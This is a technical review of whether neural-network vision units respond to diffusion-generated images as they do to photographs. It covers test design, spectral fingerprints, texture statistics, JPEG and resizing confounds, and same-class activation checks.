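# Whether vision units respond to diffusion-generated images as they do to photographs

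## The question and the terms it needs

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image as input and computes something from it, such as a class label or a list of the objects in view. Researchers who study what the parts of such a network respond to increasingly make their test images with a text-to-image diffusion model, a program that turns a written prompt into a picture. In a typical test, a labelling method might describe one part of an image classifier as a detector of coffee mugs. The researchers then generate fifty images of coffee mugs with a diffusion model and run them through the classifier. If the part activates strongly on nearly all of them, the researchers conclude that the description is right.

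But the classifier is normally used on photographs, and all fifty mugs came from a generator. The test's result applies to photographed mugs only if that part of the network responds to generated mugs roughly as it does to photographed ones. It might instead respond to some texture that the generator leaves in every image, whether or not the image shows a mug. Or it might respond strongly to photographed mugs and weakly to generated ones, in which case the test would lead us to reject a correct description.

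Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) studied almost exactly this case in *CoSy*. They found that the "coffee mug" output of ResNet18, a small classifier, had heavily overlapping responses to generated and photographed mugs. This case is easy because the classifier's training fixed the meaning of that output in advance, and a labelled set of mug photographs already existed. Most parts of a network have neither a predefined meaning nor a labelled set of photographs to test them with.

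### Units, activations and AUC

A unit is one element of a vision model whose response a researcher can measure. The field uses its terms loosely. For example, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) uses "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably. A unit may be a single neuron or a convolutional channel, which applies one small filter at every position in the image. It may also be a learned feature direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons that a second network has identified as useful. Tests with generated images now include learned feature directions too. In *AnyBottle* (2026), an AI agent labels them with the help of a text-to-image tool.

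A unit's activation is the number it outputs for an image. A convolutional channel outputs a map of numbers, one per position, so researchers have to reduce the map to one number. Kopf and colleagues average over positions, as do Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*. The activation then depends partly on how much of the image an object fills. A small mug that excites the channel at three of forty-nine positions produces a lower average than a mug that fills the frame, even if the channel responds equally strongly wherever either mug appears.

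To judge a description, researchers compare activations on images that show the concept with activations on images that do not. A common measure is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen image that shows the concept gets a higher activation than a randomly chosen image that does not.

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{\text{number of pairs in which the concept image scores higher}}{\text{number of all pairs}}$$

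Three mug images and four others give twelve pairs with one of each. If the mug image has the higher activation in nine of them, the AUC is 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The AUC depends only on the order of the activations, so doubling them all or adding five to each doesn't change it.

*CoSy* applies this measure to generated images of the concept and comparison photographs, so the two groups differ in both concept and origin. The concept effect is the change in activation due to the mug. The origin effect is the change due to the image being generated, with its content held fixed. A unit with a large positive origin effect and no concept effect would have an AUC near 1 for "coffee mug", and also for an unrelated concept such as "submarine". Separating the two effects requires a two-by-two design that includes photographs and generated images, both with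 and without the concept.

### How a latent diffusion model makes an image

Many of the generators in these tests are latent diffusion models, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. "Latent" refers to the compressed space in which the diffusion process runs. An autoencoder supplies that space. Its encoder shrinks an image to a small grid of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the image from the grid. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64.

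A separate network, the denoiser, works on the small grids. During training, the researchers take a compressed image, add random noise $\epsilon$ in an amount that depends on a step number $t$, and show the denoiser the noisy result $z_t$ along with a text $y$ that describes the image. The denoiser learns to predict the noise, by making the average of

$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, y) \rVert^2$$

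as small as possible, where $\epsilon_\theta$ is its prediction.

To draw a mug, the program first fills a grid with pure noise. The denoiser estimates what part of the grid is noise, the program removes some of that noise, and the cycle repeats, often for tens of steps. The prompt "coffee mug" enters at every step through cross-attention, a mechanism that lets each position in the grid draw on the words of the prompt, so the shape that emerges is a mug. At the end, the decoder turns the finished grid into pixels in a single pass.

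So the prompt steers the content, but the decoder produces every pixel, whatever the content. Rombach and colleagues also chose the compression to drop fine detail that people cannot perceive, but the units of a vision model may still respond to that detail. Some newer generators skip the compression. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva, 2026) includes one, PixelDiT, that has no autoencoder and runs the diffusion directly on pixels. Findings about one generator's decoder therefore may not apply to all generated images.

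### Why researchers use generated images

The alternative is to search a large collection of photographs, as people did for years. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the collection may not contain the photograph that would show what a unit responds to. And if a unit fires on a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph doesn't show whether the bird or the branch is responsible. These searches have become harder as descriptions have become more open-ended. A method that can label a unit with any English phrase will produce phrases for which nobody has gathered photographs, and Kopf and colleagues give this as their reason for generating the images instead.

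Researchers also use generated images because they can control the content. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that can put a bow tie on a pet and then on a child, to test whether a unit responds to the tie or to its wearer. It can also edit antelope horns onto a horse, a scene unlikely to appear in any photograph collection. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) generates images of a concept and of similar concepts (perhaps a mug and a teacup), with captions written so that each image contains one and not the other. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to the scores of whole models. Its agent might propose that a model recognises teachers by the classroom behind them, then test this on generated images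 of teachers with and without classrooms.

In these with-and-without designs, a generator produces both groups of images, so an origin effect that is the same for every image cancels out of the comparison. This is better than comparing generated mugs with photographs of other things, but it does not show whether the contrast would appear in photographs. Researchers also still use photographs. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that their agent described units less accurately when they removed either the photographs that activate a unit most or the ability to generate new images. A separate problem is that a generator may draw the wrong thing, and the unit may then be responding correctly to an image that does not show what the prompt described.

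### Three senses of "responds the same"

The claim that a unit responds to generated images as it does to photographs can mean at least three things, and one of them can be true when another is false.

*Equal levels* means that the unit's activation is about as high for generated mugs as for photographed mugs, and likewise for other concepts. *Equal ranking* means that ranking concepts by the unit's activation gives the same order for both kinds of image. *Same route* means that the same earlier units produce the activation for both kinds of image.

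Ranking can survive when levels do not. Suppose a unit had these average activations (the numbers are invented):

| Concept | Photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee mug | 6 | 9 |
| Teacup | 4 | 7 |
| Bowl | 2 | 5 |
| Dog | 1 | 4 |

The origin effect is 3 for every concept, so responses to generated images are far too high, but the order of the concepts and the gaps between them are the same as for photographs. Comparing generated mugs with generated bowls therefore gives the right answer about photographs. But a researcher who compares generated bowls with photographed teacups gets 5 against 4 and wrongly concludes that the unit responds more to bowls. A threshold chosen on photographs also gives wrong results on generated images. If the threshold is 5, only mugs reach it among photographs, but mugs, teacups and bowls all reach it among generated images.

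Even if a unit's average response to one concept is the same for generated images and photographs, the ranking of concepts can differ. If generated mugs had averaged 6, as photographed mugs did, generated bowls could still have averaged 7 and ranked above them, and a check on mugs alone would have missed this.

The same-route claim is the hardest to test because a unit could reach the same activation in different ways. A mug unit might fire on photographs because earlier units have detected a handle and a rim, but fire on generated images because earlier units have detected a certain smoothness of glaze. Nguyen and colleagues show that a unit can reach a high activation by an unusual route. They used an optimisation procedure to build patterns of high-frequency noise that people can't recognise but that strongly activate a chosen unit. This doesn't establish whether prompted images ever do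 anything similar.

*Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman, 2026) addresses the closely related question of whether a photograph and its generated partner activate the same units. The study recorded the 64 units in the last dense layer of a scene classifier and counted a unit as active if it reached 80 per cent of its highest activation on any photograph. By this strict standard, photographs activated 0.80 units on average. The average number of those same units that the generated partners also activated was 0.06 when the generator had only a text prompt, and 0.16 when it also had the photograph.

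The design produces much of this apparent collapse. The count includes only units that the photograph had already activated above the threshold, so the generated image can match the photograph's count but never exceed it. A second photograph of a similar room would probably score lower too. The team's own control also suggests this, because JPEG compression of the photographs lowered the count with no generator involved, although it failed to reproduce several of the study's other differences. A fairer count would also start from the units that the generated image activates and check how many of them the photograph activates. Even then, measuring one layer near the output could not show how the signal reached it.

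How closely a unit's responses to generated images must match its responses to photographs depends on what the researcher wants to claim. To show that "coffee mug" describes a unit better than "bowl" does, it is enough that the unit ranks generated images in the same order as the corresponding photographs. If the researcher compares generated images with photographs directly, or applies a fixed threshold, the response levels must match. Both kinds of image need to produce the response by the same route through the network only if the claim is about how the network computes it.

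### Out of distribution, for which model?

People who distrust generated test images often call them "out of distribution", meaning that they differ from the model's training images in a way that may change how the model processes them. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines test data as out of distribution when $P_{\text{train}}(X,Y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(X,Y)$, where $X$ is the input and $Y$ its label. The mismatch can come from new categories or from covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the labels keep their meaning. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a system deployed at night, whose performance may drop even if all the categories are familiar. A generated image of a mug is still correctly labelled "mug", so any shift from photographs to generated images of the same categories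 would be a covariate shift.

The definition compares images with a particular model's training data, so whether generated images are out of distribution depends on the model. ResNet18 in the mug case learned from ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs collected years before latent diffusion existed. Encoders trained on recent web data, however, have probably learned from some generated images. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) counted the addresses from two large image-generation sites in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found a rapid rise from 2023 on. This count is only indirect evidence about any one training set.

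Zhou and colleagues argue that exposure to generated images is part of what lets a model's features separate them from photographs, so we can't assume that these newer models treat the two kinds of image alike. If an image is out of distribution, that is a reason to check how a unit responds to it, but the response may still be normal even when the image is unlike any in training.

### Matched pairs

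Researchers test this by showing a unit photographs and generated images with the same content. The comparison depends on how strictly they define "the same", and studies use matched pairs of three levels of strictness.

The loosest grade of matching is by class, as when photographs of coffee mugs are compared with images generated from the prompt "coffee mug". Background, viewpoint, lighting and the size of the mug in the frame can still differ, perhaps systematically. Kopf and colleagues describe their generated images as prototypical for the description. If generated mugs are larger and cleaner than photographed ones, a unit may respond more strongly to them because of those differences rather than because they are generated, particularly when its activation is an average over positions.

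Matching by caption narrows this down. Sen Sarma and colleagues built each prompt from a photograph's scene label and the list of objects in it. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of visual neurons in monkeys, uses more detailed text. A language model writes several sentences about an image, and a generator draws a new image from them. Whatever the text omits still varies, and even a long caption gives little detail about exact layout or lighting. Caption matching also doesn't control for how the photograph was made. According to *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), vision encoders pick up traces of cameras and image processing because those traces correlate with content in the training data. A unit could therefore distinguish a photograph from its caption-matched generated image by camera traces alone, without responding to anything the generator introduced.

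The strictest grade is the near-identical pair. Cozzolino and colleagues take a photograph, run the diffusion process backwards to turn it part of the way into noise, and then run it forwards again. Up to about 60 per cent of the full depth, the regenerated copy keeps the content of the original. This pairing comes closest to the definition of the origin effect, but the copy has been through both the autoencoder and the denoiser, and either could be responsible for any difference found. Sen Sarma and colleagues also tried a match between the near-identical pair and the caption match, giving the generator the photograph together with a prompt, but low-resolution photographs came out visibly distorted.

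Comparing photographs with their regenerated copies is strict, but it doesn't show how a unit responds to scenes composed by the generator. A regenerated copy keeps the framing, clutter and lighting of the original photograph, whereas the generator composes the images in an actual test of a unit from a prompt. A unit could respond identically to every photograph and its copy and still respond unusually to mugs in these newly composed scenes.

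## How generated images differ from photographs in spectrum, texture and fingerprint

If a photograph and a generated image had the same pixels, every unit would respond to them identically, so any origin effect must start with a difference in the images. Researchers can measure such differences without running a vision model. Most of the measurements come from image forensics, a field that tries to tell generated images from photographs. A forensic detector can pick up a trace too faint or too fine to change a particular unit's activation, so a measured difference doesn't show that the unit is affected, though it is a reason to check.

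### The power law of photographs

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each with a frequency, a direction and a strength. Low frequencies carry the broad shapes of a scene, and high frequencies carry edges, grain and fine texture. Frequency is usually measured in cycles per pixel. The highest frequency along a row is 0.5, at which the pixels alternate between light and dark. The power at a frequency is the squared strength of the wave there.

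In photographs, average power falls with frequency roughly as a power law:

$$S(f) \propto f^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 2$$

With $\alpha = 2$, doubling the frequency divides the power by four.

To compute a mean spectrum, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*, took 1,000 images from each source, applied the Fourier transform to each, squared the strengths and averaged the results:

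$$S(k,l) = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000} |X_i(k,l)|^2$$

Here $X_i$ is the transform of image $i$, and $k$ and $l$ index the horizontal and vertical frequencies. Averaging the resulting two-dimensional map over rings around its centre gives a radial spectrum, a single curve from coarse to fine detail. Averaging it within wedges gives an angular spectrum, which shows how the power is distributed across directions. The team compared each generator only with its own training photographs, so that differences in subject matter would not be mistaken for differences between generated images and photographs.

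That precaution matters because sets of photographs differ from one another. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) fits an exponent of 2.45 to 100,000 images cropped and resized to 512 × 512 pixels. The difference between exponents of 2 and 2.45 adds up to about 4 decibels (dB) over three doublings of frequency, where 3 dB is a factor of two in power. Someone who compares generated images with an unrelated set of photographs could find a gap of that size that the generator did not cause.

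### Extracting a fingerprint

A mean spectrum mostly reflects what the images show. To isolate the faint pattern that a generator leaves in all its images, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022), in *On the Detection of Synthetic Images Generated by Diffusion Models*, borrowed a procedure that forensic researchers use to identify individual cameras:

1. Run each image $X_i$ through a denoising filter $D$ and subtract the result, which leaves a residual $R_i = X_i - D(X_i)$. The scene is mostly gone, and grain and faint traces remain.
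2. Average the residuals of 1,000 images from the same generator.
3. Take the Fourier transform of the average.
4. Look for isolated peaks. Each one marks a pattern that repeats at a regular interval.

The procedure assumes that each residual is the sum of a fixed fingerprint and random noise that differs from image to image. Averaging preserves the fingerprint and divides the noise by the square root of the number of images, which is about 32 for 1,000 images. A fingerprint one-tenth as strong as the noise in a single image is therefore about three times as strong as the noise left after averaging 1,000 images. The Fourier transform makes a repeating fingerprint stand out further because it concentrates the pattern in a few frequencies and spreads the remaining noise over all of them.

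The 2022 study found clear peaks for three diffusion models (GLIDE, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion) and much weaker ones for two others (ADM and DALL·E 2). But these peaks appear in an average of 1,000 residuals, whereas a unit processes one image at a time, and in a single image the fingerprint may be much weaker than the grain. The peaks therefore don't show that any unit responds to the pattern.

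### Why upsampling and the decoder leave periodic traces

The decoder of a latent diffusion model has to turn a small grid into a large picture, usually by doubling the width and height several times. The simplest way to double a row of $N$ numbers is to insert a zero after each one. The Fourier transform of the longer row is then

$$Y(k) = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i k (2n)/(2N)} = X(k).$$

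The small grid's spectrum, $X$, repeats every $N$ frequencies, and the enlarged grid's spectrum, $Y$, covers $2N$, so $Y$ contains $X$ twice. The extra copy falls in the high frequencies, where the small grid had nothing. Its most visible part is the copy of the average brightness, which appears as a sharp peak.

*Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* (2019) gives this derivation for generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion. GANs are trained to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, misclassifies as real. Two successive upsampling steps left bright spots in the spectrum of a GAN-generated face, at a quarter and three quarters of the spectrum's width. *Defects of Convolutional Decoder Networks in Frequency Representation* (2022) adds that later layers can pass such peaks on to the output.

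Designers can instead fill the gaps by interpolation, copying or averaging neighbouring values. This weakens the extra copies but also tends to weaken genuine fine detail. In the experiments of *Watch your Up-Convolution* (2020), zero insertion followed by a learned filter produced too much high-frequency power, while interpolation produced too little. The usual 3-by-3 filters were too small to correct such a wide band. *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* (2021), however, found that learned filters did remove the excess on toy data once the training loss penalised errors in the spectrum.

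If a latent diffusion model's decoder enlarges the latent grid eightfold, each cell can be pictured as becoming a block of 8 by 8 pixels. The decoder applies the same weights to every cell, so a small systematic error at one place in the block recurs every eight pixels and produces peaks in the spectrum at multiples of 1/8 cycles per pixel. In the 2023 study by Corvi and colleagues, two latent diffusion models that enlarged the grid fourfold had peaks at multiples of 1/4, and a third that enlarged it eightfold had peaks at multiples of 1/8. The models were also trained on different photographs, but that seems unlikely to explain why the peaks fell at exactly these frequencies.

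An autoencoder isn't necessary for such peaks, though. GLIDE has none and still left clear ones.

Upsampling may not be the only cause. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, point to activation functions, the simple nonlinear steps between a network's layers. Nonlinear functions create new frequencies. For example, squaring a wave of frequency $k$ gives a wave of frequency $2k$, since $\cos^2(kt) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cos(2kt)$. A deep decoder repeats such steps many times, so power can build up at the top of the spectrum. The team found that the spectrum of generated images turned upwards near its highest frequency, while that of photographs kept falling to the end. They call this upturn spectral tail uplift.

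To test the explanation, they passed photographs through the Stable Diffusion autoencoder and measured the rise in power from the lowest point of the spectrum's tail to its end. With the trained weights, the rise was 0.14 in base-10 logarithms, or about 38 per cent more power. With random weights it was 0.06, and with the activation functions removed it was zero. Eight other autoencoders and tokenisers gave similar results. The comparisons with random weights and without activation functions are weaker evidence than they look, because the altered networks presumably no longer produce anything like the original image. Still, the intact autoencoder produced the rise from photographs without a denoiser, so decoding alone can cause it.

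### Too much fine detail or too little?

Early studies disagreed about how much high-frequency power generated images have. Most work on GANs had found more than in photographs. *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes* (Ricker, Damm and colleagues, 2022) compared five GANs with five diffusion models, all trained on the same bedroom photographs, by averaging the spectra of 10,000 images from each. The diffusion models tended to have too little power towards the highest frequencies, most noticeably three that work directly on pixels (DDPM, IDDPM and ADM). The spectrum of the one latent diffusion model instead had a visible grid and raised high frequencies, much like a GAN's. Ricker and colleagues suspected that the cause was its autoencoder, which was trained against a discriminator, as GANs are.

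The 2023 study by Corvi and colleagues found that, at frequencies from 0.2 to 0.5, the spectra of generated images departed from the power law in one or more ranges. Photographs usually, but not always, had more power than generated images at intermediate frequencies. The angular spectra also differed, and the generators reproduced detail along the diagonals especially poorly. Yet *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) cites Corvi and colleagues as observing that diffusion models often shift power towards high frequencies.

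These findings can be reconciled because, compared with a photograph, a generated image can have less power over a broad middle range of frequencies, sharp peaks at a few frequencies and slightly more power at the very top. Conclusions about "high frequencies" depend on which of these the researcher measured. A vision unit is affected only by power in the band it responds to. A unit tuned to diagonal stripes four pixels apart might therefore receive less power from a generated image than from a photograph, even if the generated image has more high-frequency power in total.

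Ricker and colleagues also proposed that the shortfall occurs because the standard training loss gives too little weight to the last denoising steps. A diffusion model settles the layout of a picture early in denoising and its finest detail in the last few steps, where predicting the noise is hardest because so little is left. The standard loss weights all steps equally, whereas a loss derived from the likelihood of the data would give the last ones much more weight. The team tracked the spectrum of ADM's images through 1,000 steps and compared it with that of 50,000 photographs. The match was best about ten steps before the end, when the images still contained visible noise, and the remaining steps removed too much of it. This shows where the shortfall arises, but confirming the cause would require retraining the same model with different weights on the steps.

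The shortfall also shrank when the model took more steps. Two researchers who use the same generator and prompts may therefore test a unit on images with different spectra if they use different numbers of steps.

The autoencoder can lose fine detail for a similar reason. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, explains that a decoder trained to minimise squared error tends to average the possible outputs. Suppose the compressed code doesn't record whether a dark hair falls on pixel 10 or pixel 11. The output with the smallest expected error is a blurred, half-dark line across both. Training against a discriminator discourages blur, which may be why latent diffusion models can produce too much fine detail instead.

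### Measurements on newer generators

Later studies differ on the direction of the spectral gap between generated images and photographs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Frequency Forgery Clues for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, compared photographs with images of the same classes from several diffusion models, 1,000 at a time, and found that the gap widened steadily from low to high frequencies. They describe the generated images as usually smoother than photographs and, like Ricker and colleagues, trace the lost detail to the final denoising steps. The curve they fitted to the gap gives its absolute value, and the underlying differences include a scaling factor, so the curve is of little use for judging the gap's size or direction.

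Li and colleagues examined a wider range of generators, including GANs, diffusion models and newer models that build an image piece by piece. Some produced images with too much high-frequency power and others with too little, but they all shared an upturn at the end of the spectrum's tail.

*SPAE* (2026) compares the spectra of two sets of compressed grids from latent diffusion systems, before the decoder turns them into pixels. One set came from encoding photographs, and the other from a diffusion model generating the same ImageNet classes. With a standard autoencoder, the two sets had almost the same spectrum, apart from small deviations at high frequencies. If this holds for text-to-image models, much of the spectral gap between finished images and photographs comes from the autoencoder rather than the denoiser. With a newer kind of autoencoder, whose compressed space comes from a pretrained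 vision encoder, the generated grids had clearly less power from the middle frequencies upwards, so the source of the gap may depend on the autoencoder's design.

*Order within Chaos* (2026) attributes some of the loss to the autoencoder and some to the denoiser. It assumes that the autoencoder smooths away pixel-to-pixel sensor noise and that the denoiser then produces too little variation at high frequencies. The paper derives consequences from these assumptions, so it explains how a deficit could arise but does not measure one.

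Fingerprints also differ between generators. *Decoupling Semantics and Fingerprints* (2026) subtracts the mean spectrum of Stable Diffusion images from that of images by ProGAN, a GAN, and both the stripes of one and the spots of the other remain visible. The paper presents this as evidence that fingerprints add together without interfering, so that one image could carry both intact. The subtraction shows only that the two patterns occupy mostly different frequencies, but this means a unit could respond to one generator's fingerprint and not to the other's at all.

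### Texture

A power spectrum records how strong each wave is but not how the waves line up. If we shuffle the waves' alignment in a photograph of a mug, the spectrum stays the same but the mug turns into a cloudy blur. Edges, threads and strands of hair depend on alignment. Two images with identical spectra can therefore have very different textures, and a unit may respond strongly to one and not at all to the other.

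Photographs have regularities of this kind too. *Statistics of Deep Generated Images* (2017) reviews several, including that responses to simple filters do not follow a bell curve. A filter that detects fine edges barely responds over most of a photograph and responds very strongly in a few places. Kurtosis measures how extreme those rare responses are. *DIFFNAT* (2023) split images into frequency bands and measured how much the kurtosis varied between bands. It varied least in photographs and more in images from three diffusion systems that are now old.

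*TRIG* (2026) scores texture with a trained network that marks where an image departs from natural texture statistics. Photographs had the highest median scores and the smallest spread. Generated images scored lower and varied more, especially those from ADM and two GANs. Both sets of photographs came from ImageNet, so their shared source may explain part of their consistency. Generated images departed more from natural texture in the main object, which scored lower than the background. In photographs, the two had nearly equal scores, about 0.015 apart.

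This is a problem for the with-and-without designs described earlier, which cancel the origin effect only if it is the same with and without the concept. If unnatural texture is concentrated on the main object, adding a mug to a scene also adds unnatural texture, and a unit that responds to that texture will look like a mug detector.

### How compression and resizing imitate a difference of origin

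All of these comparisons depend on how the researchers stored the files. Most photographs in research collections are JPEGs. JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and discards fine detail within each, which leaves a faint grid. Generated images usually come as PNG files, whose compression discards no detail.

The JPEG block grid has the same period as the trace left by a decoder that enlarges eightfold, so both can produce spectral peaks at multiples of 1/8. Generators can also learn to reproduce the grid. Corvi and colleagues (2023) found it in images from two diffusion models trained only on JPEG photographs of quality 75. It did not appear in images from the same kinds of model trained on ImageNet, where the grid is barely visible.

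In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) showed that differences in compression can mislead detectors. They studied GenImage, a large benchmark that pairs ImageNet photographs (mostly JPEGs of quality 96) with uncompressed images from eight generators. Detectors trained on it seemed to work well, but they began to classify many of the generated test images as photographs when the team compressed those images even slightly.

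Compression could have destroyed the generator's traces. To address this, the team compressed uncompressed photographs of faces, which contain no such traces. They used a detector trained on images from Midjourney, a commercial generator.

| JPEG quality | Photographs correctly classified |
|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 80.45% |
| 95 | 94.84% |
| 90 | 98.93% |
| 80 | 99.95% |
| 60 | 100.0% |

These photographs had the same origin in every row. The detector had partly learned to recognise JPEG compression, and a vision unit could respond to compression in the same way.

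Size caused a similar problem. Each generator in GenImage produces square images of one fixed size, from 128 to 1,024 pixels a side depending on the generator, while the photographs vary in size and are typically around 450 pixels. The detector resizes everything to 224 pixels, so generated images and photographs are resized by different amounts. Detectors did worst on photographs about as large as the generated images they were trained on, as one would expect if they relied partly on size.

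Grommelt and colleagues then retrained the detectors on images matched in compression, approximate size and class. Average accuracy across generators rose from 71.7 to 82.7 per cent for one architecture and from 74.1 to 85.8 per cent for another, although the training set was three quarters smaller. Accuracy should have collapsed if the two kinds of image differed only in file handling, so there is a real difference between them, and the detectors learned it better without the false cue. Some of this difference may still come from the images' sources, because Stable Diffusion learned from web images with a different style from ImageNet's.

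Forensic researchers have since adopted several precautions. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) uses one test set in which neither the photographs nor the generated images have been JPEG-compressed, and another in which both have similar JPEG quality. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports results separately for compressed and uncompressed photographs, which shows when a detector depends on the format. Other researchers train detectors on photographs that have been passed through an autoencoder, so that their content and size match those of the originals.

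Resizing can also remove a real difference before the image reaches any unit. If a classifier shrinks a 512-pixel image to 224 pixels, the smaller image can hold only frequencies up to about 0.22 cycles per original pixel. Of the decoder peaks at 1/8, 1/4, 3/8 and 1/2 along each axis, only the one at 1/8 remains. The tail uplift that Li and colleagues measured disappears completely, because it lies in the top 30 per cent of the frequency range. If the resizing program doesn't smooth the image first, the lost frequencies reappear as false coarser patterns. Images from a 256-pixel generator such as ADM keep frequencies up to 0.44, so more of their traces reach the classifier. A spectrum measured at full size may therefore be a poor guide to what a unit receives, and it is safer to measure it after the model's own preprocessing.

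In their 2022 study, Corvi and colleagues cropped, shrank and compressed photographs and generated images, as a social network might. Over twelve generators, the average AUC of a detector based on the frequency spectrum fell from 0.75 to 0.53, close to chance. The best detector in the study, a neural network that works on the pixels, fell only from 0.93 to 0.91. Spectral peaks are evidently fragile, and the network must have been using something else as well.

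### What a spectral gap does to a unit

How much would a gap in the spectrum change an activation? For the simplest kind of unit we can work it out. Let the unit begin with a linear filter, which multiplies the wave at each frequency $f$ by a factor $H(f)$. The power of that wave is then multiplied by $|H(f)|^2$, and adding up over all frequencies gives the variance of the filter's response:

$$\sigma^2 = \int |H(f)|^2\, S(f)\, df$$

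This calculation excludes mean brightness, so the response averages zero. If generated images have 3 dB less power than photographs throughout the filter's band, $S(f)$ is half as large there. The variance of the response also halves, and its standard deviation falls to $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$ of its value for photographs.

Most units then apply a threshold. Suppose the unit outputs zero when the response is below $\theta$ and outputs the excess when it is above. If the responses follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the mean activation is

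$$\sigma\,\big[\varphi(c) - c\,(1 - \Phi(c))\big], \qquad c = \theta/\sigma,$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $c$ and $\Phi$ is the area to its left. With a natural standard deviation of 1, a 3 dB deficit has these effects:

| Threshold, in natural standard deviations | Mean activation, photographs | Mean activation, 3 dB deficit | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.282 | 29% |
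| 1 | 0.083 | 0.025 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.0085 | 0.0005 | 94% |

The higher the threshold, the more the unit's activation depends on rare strong responses, which decline fastest when the spread of responses narrows. At a threshold of two standard deviations, a power deficit that a viewer might not notice removes nearly all of the unit's activation, while 3 dB of excess power would raise its mean activation about sixfold.

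This is an illustration, not an estimate for any real unit. The 3 dB is a round number, and the studies above don't report the gap within the band of a particular filter. The Gaussian assumption is also wrong for photographs, whose filter responses include more extreme values than a Gaussian predicts. With a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, the fall at the highest threshold is still large, at 78 per cent.

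The calculation fits early layers best. A unit in the first layer of a convolutional network is a small linear filter followed by a simple nonlinear step, and its frequency band is fixed, so the spectrum of the images largely determines how much its response varies. A unit near the output combines thousands of such responses through many nonlinear steps, and it may depend mostly on how edges line up, which the spectrum doesn't capture. For example, a late unit that responds to mugs might detect the outline of a handle from fairly low frequencies, where generated images and photographs differ least, so losing some fine texture would hardly affect it. But a small spectral gap could affect the unit a great deal if it relies on the glaze or takes its input from early units that have nearly stopped responding.

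## Unit activations on generated and real images of the same class

Researchers can't predict from a spectrum how a late unit will respond, but they can measure its activations directly. In the simplest experiment, they choose a unit whose meaning is already known and compare its activations on photographs and generated images of the same thing. Kopf and colleagues ran this experiment to check *CoSy*, their procedure for scoring descriptions of units. The experiment is still the most direct test of whether the two kinds of image produce the same response.

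### The same-class check

The team used four classifiers trained on ImageNet, of which three are convolutional networks (ResNet18, DenseNet161 and GoogLeNet) and one is a transformer (ViT-B/16), which treats an image as a sequence of patches. They picked 50 output units at random in each classifier. Each output unit stands for one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so its correct description is the class name. For each class, they generated 50 images with Stable Diffusion XL, a latent diffusion model, and recorded how strongly the class's unit responded to these images and to photographs of the class.

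They summarised the comparison with the mean activation difference (MAD). In the first version of the paper this was a plain difference between two averages. *LINE* (2026), a newer labelling method whose evaluation uses the same scores, gives a standardised form:

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{gen}} - \bar{a}_{\text{photo}}}{s_{\text{photo}}}$$

Here $\bar{a}_{\text{gen}}$ and $\bar{a}_{\text{photo}}$ are the unit's average activations on generated images and on photographs, and $s_{\text{photo}}$ is the standard deviation of its activations on photographs. Dividing by $s_{\text{photo}}$ lets us compare units with different scales. A MAD of 0.5 means that generated images activate the unit half a standard deviation more than photographs do.

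On average, generated images activated the class units slightly more than photographs of the same class did, but the average difference was within one standard deviation of zero. The "coffee mug" unit, whose overlapping responses were the opening example, was typical. Kopf and colleagues concluded that the models respond similarly to both kinds of image.

The slight excess may be due to framing rather than to the images being generated. The prompt was "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the class name, so the generated mugs probably filled more of the frame than the photographed ones.

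The team had chosen this prompt by measuring how similar its images were to photographs. They used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to turn generated images and photographs of the same class into vectors. They then took the cosine similarity of the vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The table shows the average similarities for Stable Diffusion XL over 50 classes each from ImageNet and Places365 (a set of scene photographs). The last column is for generated ImageNet images compared with one another.

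| Prompt | Similarity to ImageNet photographs | Similarity to Places365 photographs | Similarity among generated ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a [concept]" | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| "a painting of [concept]" | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| "photo of [concept]" | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| "realistic photo of [concept]" | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| "realistic photo of a close up of [concept]" | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.89 |

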